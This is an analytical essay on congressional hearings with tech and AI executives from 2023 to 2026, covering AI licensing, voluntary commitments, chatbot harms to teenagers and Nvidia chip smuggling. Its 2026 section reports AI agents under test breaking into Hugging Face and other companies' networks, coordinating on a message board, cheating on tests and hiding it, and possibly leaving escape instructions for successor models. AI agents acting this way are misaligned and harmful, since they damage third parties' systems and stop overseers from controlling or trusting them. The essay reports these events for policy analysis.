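Jordan's supporters say his subpoenas exposed government censorship, and the documents do show that officials pressed the companies hard. Much of this was already coming out in a lawsuit that Missouri and Louisiana had filed in 2022, but the committee added the companies' private reactions, which the officials' emails could not show. It is less clear whether the pressure was unlawful. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the states' case because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgment, caused the removals they complained of. The Court did not decide whether the administration had coerced anyone.

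Critics answer that the subpoenas were also government pressure on speech. Their best evidence concerns smaller targets than Meta. Jordan's committee also demanded documents from academics who studied misinformation and from an advertisers' group that helped brands avoid harmful content. The group closed in August 2024, a month after a hostile committee report and two days after Elon Musk's company X sued it. Stanford University cut back its research center that year after heavy legal costs, though it blamed expiring grants and denied giving in to pressure. The subpoenas to the platforms required them to hand over documents, not to change their policies. But Jordan could threaten Zuckerberg with contempt, while White House officials had no legal order behind their emails, so it is difficult to regard the emails as coercion and the subpoenas as harmless.

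Meta made the largest change, and the 2024 election explains its timing better than the subpoenas do. Meta kept its US fact-checkers for almost two years after the first subpoena, then dropped them nine weeks after Trump won and thirteen days before he took office. Zuckerberg called the election "a cultural tipping point". Trump had threatened him with prison during the campaign, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to such threats, Trump said, "Probably." Meta also gave $1 million to the inauguration and paid $25 million that month to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts. It initially kept its fact-checkers in other countries, which suggests that poor work was not the only reason it dropped the US ones.

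The 2024 election cannot explain all of these changes. Zuckerberg sent his letter ten weeks before the vote, and YouTube had stopped removing false claims about the 2020 election in June 2023, four months after Jordan's first subpoena. YouTube wrote its 2025 letter in direct response to the committee's investigation, although six days later the company agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a similar Trump lawsuit. Jordan can fairly claim credit for the two letters, since neither company had an obvious reason to write one without his inquiry, but he has a much weaker claim to the end of fact-checking.

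## AI executives before Congress, 2023 to 2025

The heads of social media companies mostly went to Congress to defend themselves, but Sam Altman of OpenAI went to ask for regulation. On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told senators that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Congress passed no licensing law in between, and the first American laws on frontier AI came from California and New York.

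### Altman's three proposals

Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. He appeared with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticizes the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day.

In Hendrix's transcript, Altman answered by proposing a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also proposed safety standards with specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit whether the model met the standards.

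Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what threshold would determine which models needed a license. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to build a model, though the threshold would have to change as methods improved. He preferred to base it on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Developers of models below the threshold would not need a license. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he meant future systems, not the models of 2023, so the plan would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time.

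Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted rules for risky uses of AI, enforced largely by existing regulators, rather than general regulation of the technology. Lindsey Graham, who had compared AI to nuclear power plants, said he could not understand how anyone could think an agency was unnecessary. Hirono doubted that a licensing system could cover a technology with so many uses. Critics outside the hearing objected that licenses would protect the companies already in the lead. Altman's proposed exemption for small developers only partly answers this objection, because developers would lose the exemption at about the point when they could compete with OpenAI.

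### A friendly reception

Dick Durbin, the committee's chairman, called the session historic and said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. He was one of at least four senators who supported a new agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run it. Nobody had internal documents to question Altman with. In one of the more awkward moments, Marcus pointed out that Altman had not answered Blumenthal's question about his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

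The evening before, Altman had demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 House members over dinner at the Capitol. He had it write a bill naming a post office after Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who was hosting the dinner with Mike Johnson, the future speaker. One guest called the members "riveted", according to KTVZ. *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, a New York Times article from that June, reported that Altman had met at least 100 members of Congress.

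Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributed the hearing's "chummy" tone to such private events. They probably helped, but Altman also had no scandal to answer for, and he was offering senators who regretted their inaction on social media a chance to do better. Axios (2023) noted that the companies asking for regulation were all moving as fast as they could.

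OpenAI was less enthusiastic about rules that were close to becoming law. Eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law, though he soon withdrew the remark. *Time* then reported that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to weaken that law.

### What became of licensing

Blumenthal and Hawley held another hearing in July 2023, at which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. On September 8 the senators published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Its first item was licensing by an independent body, and it also called for developers to disclose essential information about their models' training data, accuracy and safety. Four days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith,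 endorsed licensing before their subcommittee.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but he and Hawley never introduced a licensing bill. In December 2024, other senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, proposed the nearest equivalent, an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models before release. Their bill expired with that Congress two weeks later.

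In January 2025 Republicans took control of the Senate, and Ted Cruz, who opposed licensing, became chairman of the Commerce Committee. Hawley and Blumenthal tried a different approach that September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department before release, so the department could test whether people could turn them into weapons or lose control of them. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the department's findings would inform any later regulation. Congress has not passed the bill.

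In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test models for up to 30 days before full release. The process is voluntary. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", according to the Miami Herald. His 2023 proposal also included tests before release, along with an agency that could stop a company from operating.

### Forums behind closed doors

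Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow and shallow for AI. With one other Democrat and two Republicans, he organized nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended the first, along with union leaders, researchers and civil rights advocates. More than 60 senators came to listen. When Schumer asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, they all raised their hands.

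That agreement meant little, because nobody had to say what the role should be. Senators could submit written questions but not question the executives directly. Elizabeth Warren objected to this and to the exclusion of the press, and Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for Big Tech". Closed sessions can be productive, as they were when a small group was drafting the TikTok bill, but the forums had no specific text to work on.

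The four senators published the resulting roadmap on May 15, 2024. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense. They also asked Senate committees to consider laws on subjects from privacy to election deepfakes, but did not propose licensing.

A few committees did act. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, a subject its chairwoman, Amy Klobuchar, had raised with Altman a year before. In July the Commerce Committee approved several more, including one to give a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a small government office that tested models. None of these bills passed that year, but they had got through committee, so the obstacle was no longer a lack of information from executives.

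### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave before release, to share what they learned about risks, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated images and audio, and public reports on what models can and cannot do. The last two concerned AI projects that benefit society and research on social risks. Nine more companies signed later.

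The executive branch obtained these promises. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic at the White House in early May, before Altman testified. The prospect of legislation may have encouraged the companies to sign, since the commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no tests of their commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

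A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures. Some signatories also hardly develop models themselves. A high score does not show that the promise changed anything, because the company might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that future commitments be more precise and require companies to report publicly on what they did.

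Congress obtained some evidence about security that it would not have found in OpenAI's public documents. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had left the company that February, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models.

President Biden made part of the voluntary system compulsory in October 2023 by ordering developers of models above a certain computing threshold to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

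### Altman returns to talk about China

Altman testified before Cruz's committee on May 8, 2025, with Brad Smith and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the data center company CoreWeave, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Senators of both parties asked how to stay ahead of China. Altman said that this would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). He said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

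Altman had grounds to change his mind. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, and licensing only American companies could hand the lead to others. But when Graham raised China with him in 2023, Altman had answered that there would have to be some standards or controls with global effect. OpenAI's position had also shifted before DeepSeek's release or Trump's election. In August 2024 it opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models, arguing that such rules should come from Washington.

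Altman's 2023 testimony did not commit him to anything, so he could drop the proposal when the politics changed. Members in 2025 made little effort to hold him to it.

### The attempt to stop state laws

Altman also told Cruz's committee that complying with fifty different sets of state rules would be very difficult. When a senator mentioned a ten-year "learning period" in which states would hold off, he said he wasn't sure what that meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Three days later, House Republicans published a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. They must have been preparing it before he spoke, so his testimony supported the ban but did not cause it.

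The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI, and then agreed with Marsha Blackburn on a five-year version. Her state, Tennessee, had a new law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and in 2023 she had questioned Altman about a song that ChatGPT wrote for her in the style of Garth Brooks. She abandoned the compromise within about a day because she thought it still left artists and children exposed.

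On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis voting no. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, since Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they had lost. House leaders failed to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill that autumn. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

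While that fight continued, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder successor to the bill OpenAI opposed, which he had vetoed in 2024. The new law, signed on September 29, 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, and neither law requires developers to get a license.

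The congressional hearings had little direct influence on these laws. California's law grew out of the vetoed bill and a report by experts Newsom had appointed. Congress affected the state laws mainly by not passing a national law that might have overridden them.

### Parents testify about chatbots

On September 16, 2025, Hawley held a hearing at which no AI executive testified. Matthew Raine said that his 16-year-old son Adam had begun using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it about suicide. He said the chatbot discouraged Adam from telling his parents. Adam died in April 2025. Megan Garcia said her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, before he killed himself in 2024. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had harmed himself after using the same service.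 She said the company had insisted on private arbitration under terms that limited its liability to $100.

All three families had sued before the hearing, and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry. Garcia filed her case in October 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss it. Raine and his wife sued OpenAI on August 26. On September 11, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children.

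OpenAI followed the same sequence. It promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and released them on September 29. Hours before the hearing, Altman announced that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages, refuse to discuss suicide with teenagers even in fiction, and try to contact the parents of a teenager who seemed suicidal. The lawsuit best explains the parental controls. The hearing very likely determined the timing of Altman's announcement and may have strengthened the promises.

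Character.AI went further, saying on October 29 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The day before, Hawley had introduced a bill to ban such services for minors, but the company would have needed more than a day to make the decision, and it was facing several lawsuits that threatened its business. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

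### The GUARD Act

Hawley's bill, the GUARD Act, is more clearly connected to the hearing. He introduced it six weeks later alongside parents of harmed children, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The bill would ban AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, for anyone under 18. It would also require all chatbots to tell users they are not human, and companies could face criminal penalties if a chatbot engaged minors in sexual conversations or encouraged them to harm themselves.

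The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. According to Roll Call, an amendment limited age checks to companion chatbots, not general-purpose ones, and softened the criminal provision. The earlier text would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. Hawley told Fox News that the industry had lobbied fiercely until the last minute.

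*US Senate AI bill would bar kids, teens from companion chatbot use* (Whitford, 2026) reported that even the members who voted for the bill expected trouble getting it passed. The committee sent it to the full Senate on May 11, and it is still waiting for a vote. The Senate Commerce Committee has also sent the floor a competing bill, Cruz and Brian Schatz's CHATBOT Act, which relies more on parents' supervision. The House's KIDS Act has its own chatbot rules, but several senators consider it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

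*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) argues that bans and age checks repeat mistakes from social media regulation and could cut children off from useful tools. It favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The concern about losing useful tools is weaker against the amended GUARD Act, which would let teenagers use a general chatbot for homework. But Adam Raine was using a general chatbot, so the bill's ban and age checks might not have applied to him.

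States have begun regulating chatbots without waiting for Congress. By Ambrose's count, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and California and New York had already required companion services to adopt procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. In response, technology companies have pressed for wording that would exempt some of their main products, McQue (2026) found in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*.

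A bill has also addressed Jane Doe's complaint about arbitration, though a year later and in connection with another company. On November 16, 2026, Hawley and Durbin proposed to stop companies from using arbitration clauses when a minor is harmed online. The next day, they held a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox, which victims say has forced their claims into arbitration (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

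### Executives, parents and the four outcomes

The executives' testimony from 2023 to 2025 did not lead to any federal statute. Victims did far more than that testimony to bring about the TAKE IT DOWN Act. No enforcement case or court ruling can be traced to these hearings either. Congress deserves some credit only for the changes companies made around the time of the hearing where parents testified, and lawsuits were the larger cause of those changes. No change at OpenAI can be traced to Altman's appearances.

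The parents also had better evidence than senators had in 2023, when they mostly asked Altman what might go wrong. Raine had found months of his son's conversations with ChatGPT, and his lawyers quoted them at length in the lawsuit, so senators could discuss what the product had told a child.

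## AI companies and Nvidia before Congress in 2026

In 2023 senators asked Sam Altman what might go wrong with AI. By the summer of 2026 something had gone wrong at OpenAI, and he declined a Senate subcommittee's invitation to discuss it. House members did question Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, under oath for most of a day in December about chips smuggled to China. Neither inquiry had led to a law by December 5. New limits on chip sales were close to passing, but members had written most of them months before the Nvidia scandal began.

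### The Hugging Face break-in and three letters

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During the tests, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. Anthropic's agents had reportedly entered the networks of three other companies during tests, according to Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

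Altman had been in Washington the month before. He asked Congress to pay for testing AI models and not to require government approval for them, much as he had in 2025. He met House Speaker Mike Johnson, who called the meeting productive and described a light-touch framework to prevent some of AI's harms.

On August 10 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and his colleagues asked Johnson for public hearings. Stanciuc's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026) quotes their complaint that Congress had "completely failed to respond to the threats posed by AI development". They wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about what had caused the break-ins, whether the companies had been negligent and what rules would prevent a repeat. They also wanted to hear from independent experts. Members of the minority cannot call a hearing, and Johnson had given no sign of agreeing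 when they wrote to him.

The Democrats wrote to the companies on the same day. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the letter to Anthropic, with 23 questions to be answered by August 24. The members asked how OpenAI had monitored its agents during the tests, whether the agents had evaded its controls, and what precautions Anthropic had added since its own incidents. They also asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. These questions were much more specific than most of those senators asked Altman in 2023, but neither company was legally required to answer them.

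In late August, OpenAI published the findings of an internal investigation into the incident, but it had removed many details, and no committee had yet obtained them. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had also looked into the incident, though Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described their work as incomplete and limited in scope.

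### Hawley's investigation and a hearing without OpenAI

Those omissions were part of the reason Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. He chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that mainly handles disaster management, and as a member of the majority he could call a hearing. In a letter to Altman, he said it was "reckless" that OpenAI did not do more once its researchers knew the agents had gone out of control. He asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, and requested a wide range of documents about the incident and the company's policies.

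Hawley held his hearing on September 30, the day before that deadline. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined the invitation. Declining was lawful, but the chair of the full Homeland Security committee could have subpoenaed him without the minority's agreement.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had been cheating on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, and he called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, described the recent incidents as "our warning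 shots". He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and said companies should preserve people's ability to inspect its reasoning.

Hawley was most interested in liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, presenting this as ordinary American law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, partly agreed. He said state negligence and product-liability law might already cover the OpenAI case, but finding out would take a lot of confusing litigation. Criminal law would be harder to apply, because it usually depends on what a person intended, and here the agents had acted without anyone telling them to. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, where an AI agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

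Senators disagreed about China, but not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slowing American development would put the country at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was sure that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate uncontrolled in its economy. Gallego's point is fair for agents that escape control, but it does not answer Peters, who was talking about the pace of development in general.

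Unlike the 2023 hearings, which were about hypothetical dangers, this one was about an actual incident for which there was a count of the participants. Hawley's central charge was that people at OpenAI knew what was happening and did too little, but no witness from OpenAI was there to explain what they knew or why they let the test continue. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, added that companies may never report many such incidents, so nobody in government knows how common they are.

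### California's subpoena and lawsuit

In the same months, California subpoenaed OpenAI, and on November 16 it sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Because the state was already using its own powers, Hawley's hearing is unlikely to have caused the suit.

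A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had sued OpenAI earlier, on September 29, accusing it of breaking California's law on access to computers. The group sought no damages, only an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

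Neither case had produced a judgment by early December, and both could take years. If they go ahead, OpenAI will be less able to refuse requests than it is in Hawley's inquiry, because the plaintiffs can demand documents and question employees at length, and a judge can settle disputes over what the company withholds. The tobacco companies and Meta gave up most of their files this way, in cases brought largely by states.

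### Where the federal AI bills stand

On September 29, the day before the Senate hearing, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Like the commitments of July 2023, the accord came from the executive branch, not from a hearing.

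In October, senators of both parties proposed a more limited bill. It would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, Vincent (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Working through military contracts avoids the argument over a general regulator, because a company that dislikes the terms can stop selling to the Pentagon. This approach also leaves out developers that don't sell to the Pentagon.

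The broadest proposal came from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, whose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's definitions would cover existing systems. The bill has not become law.

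A general law would probably have to go through the Senate Commerce Committee. Its August package of child-safety bills also covers AI companies, but its chairman, Ted Cruz, opposes licensing. Johnson's light-touch framework and Altman's request for publicly funded testing would also let companies release models without approval. Casar and Hawley both wanted stricter rules, but neither had the votes or the committee support to pass them.

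### Megaspeed and Huang's eleven days out of office

Congress was much more willing to act on chips. The United States limits the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from helping the Chinese military. Nvidia makes most of these chips, and for years it denied that smugglers were getting them into China. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

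US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and Nvidia customer, of helping China obtain restricted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In early November 2026, news reports revealed that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. For Congress, the relationship raised the questions of whether Nvidia had been lenient with a customer under suspicion and whether Alice Huang had been able to see Nvidia's secrets.

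Three leading House Republicans asked Huang to brief them privately. By November 12 he had stepped down, Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). He was back in the job eleven days later, after President Trump vouched for him, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026). Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang later told senators Trump had called him twice while he was out, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

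Congress deserves little credit for the departure, because the news reports are enough to explain it. Unlike Charles Mitchell in 1933, Huang had lost his job and regained it before he answered any questions from Congress.

### Most of a day under oath

On December 1 Huang gave a transcribed interview to the chairmen and senior Democrats of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). He took an oath, which is unusual for such an interview. The questioning lasted more than eleven hours, and the transcript is more than 230 pages long.

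Huang answered many of the committees' questions by saying he could not remember. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). That is more than one such answer every three minutes. He said he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company. He also said he did not recall whether he still held a security clearance or whether he had told the government about Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed.

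A chief executive may honestly not know the sales figures for one customer, and anyone questioned for eleven hours will say "I don't know" many times. But Huang had 27 days to prepare, as the committee's Republicans pointed out in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), and Megaspeed was the obvious subject. These answers are even less useful to a prosecutor than the tobacco executives' statements of belief in 1994, because it is very hard to prove that a witness remembered something.

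The Republicans' own summaries also call for caution. On the night of the interview, they wrote that Alice Huang had once had unmonitored access to his phone and computer in China. Three days later, when they published the transcript, they wrote that she "could have had access". The second claim is much weaker, and readers could check it against the transcript, which the committees released with page references.

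Some answers were still useful. Huang no longer denied that smuggling had happened and called it a "complex problem". He told members it would be good for America to sell China Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than those Washington allows there. He also acknowledged that he routinely deletes his messages. He repeatedly named Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, as the person responsible for export rules and for checking customers, so the committees learned whom to press next.

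Teter gave his own interview the following day. According to Kim's public account on December 3, Teter said he had been given direct access to shape the Commerce Department's export rules before they came out and had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). If Kim's account is accurate, this may be the inquiry's most important finding. Companies often comment on draft rules, but sharing drafts with Chinese firms that the rules were meant to restrict is harder to defend.

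### Three hours before the Senate Banking Committee

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He had not acknowledged this in public before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang also told senators that he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He said Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. In a private interview two days before the hearing, according to House Republicans, Huang did not recall why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. His public answer was fuller, though he and the senators knew from the interview which questions were coming.

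Huang argued that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control what happens to its chips once they move through the supply chain. He said the company was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from news reports, as the senators were. His defense has some merit, since Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed more than a year before the scandal became public, and a manufacturer has limited power over resale. But he had known of the government's investigation since 2024, so his denial in 2025 is hard to excuse as ignorance.

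Senators of both parties were unconvinced. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, said she could not tell whether the problem was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, blamed Huang's mistakes on arrogance. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main question was how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that", not his private life (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

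Warren's second question involved the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department decides which companies may buy restricted chips. Axios had reported a growing belief within the administration that Lutnick was delaying action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that raise national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen". Lutnick had already put off one hearing. He agreed to a new date, December 17, only after threats of a subpoena, the White House's involvement and repeated negotiations with the committee's chairman, Tim Scott.

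During Huang's hearing, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed authorizing a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear again. The committee agreed by voice vote, with no audible opposition, and Republicans were now preparing to compel testimony from a member of their own president's cabinet. Scott and Warren also said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's whole board. The vote showed how much a subpoena depends on whether the majority wants to use it. Hawley had complained just as angrily about OpenAI, but far fewer of his colleagues had joined him.

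The senators still did not get a full account of the smuggling. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses what remains unknown about how the chips reached China and how many did.

### Chip bills older than the scandal

The likeliest legal result of the affair is a set of limits on chip exports in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Three measures are in line for it, as Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting:

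- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips through data centers abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent overseas.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

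None of these was a response to Huang's testimony. By mid-July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That month, Chow (2026) reported on a move to include all three in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill.

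A measure included in one version of a bill can still be dropped from the final law. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defense bill. Banks reminded Huang of this at the hearing, saying Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill and now claimed to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

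The scandal made a second defeat less likely. Within days of the first reports, lawmakers told The Straits Times that the measures had a better chance of passing (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026). On November 12 Johnson, who wanted only light regulation of AI itself, said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports. On December 3 Scott backed the bills for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026), giving the negotiators the last approval they needed.

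Scott gave it shortly before he opened the hearing, so Huang's testimony to the senators can't have persuaded him. The House interview two days earlier might have, or the prospect of chairing a televised hearing on chip smuggling while holding up a bill against it. But the scandal had already been swaying Republicans for a month, and it probably mattered more than either appearance. If the bills pass, the fairest account will be that their sponsors had done the work by summer, the scandal protected the bills from Nvidia's lobbyists, and the hearings helped keep the scandal in the news.

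The measures to rein in chip sales have not passed yet. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the odds of at least a couple of them passing at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything attached to the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Trump probably would sign, but he vetoed the defense bill in 2020.

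### The November rule and other actions

Since November 19, a separate Commerce Department rule has required companies to get a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department issued the rule under existing law. It took effect a week after Huang stepped down and twelve days before he testified, so his testimony did not cause it, although pressure from Congress over the scandal may have affected the timing. The AI Overwatch Act would impose some of the same restrictions, and a later administration would find a statute much harder to undo than a rule.

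Commerce also restricted seven Asian companies before the end of November, and federal investigators were examining whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in criminal smuggling cases that do not focus on the company. Huang says he knew in 2024 that the government was interested in Megaspeed, so enforcement had begun well before Congress questioned him.

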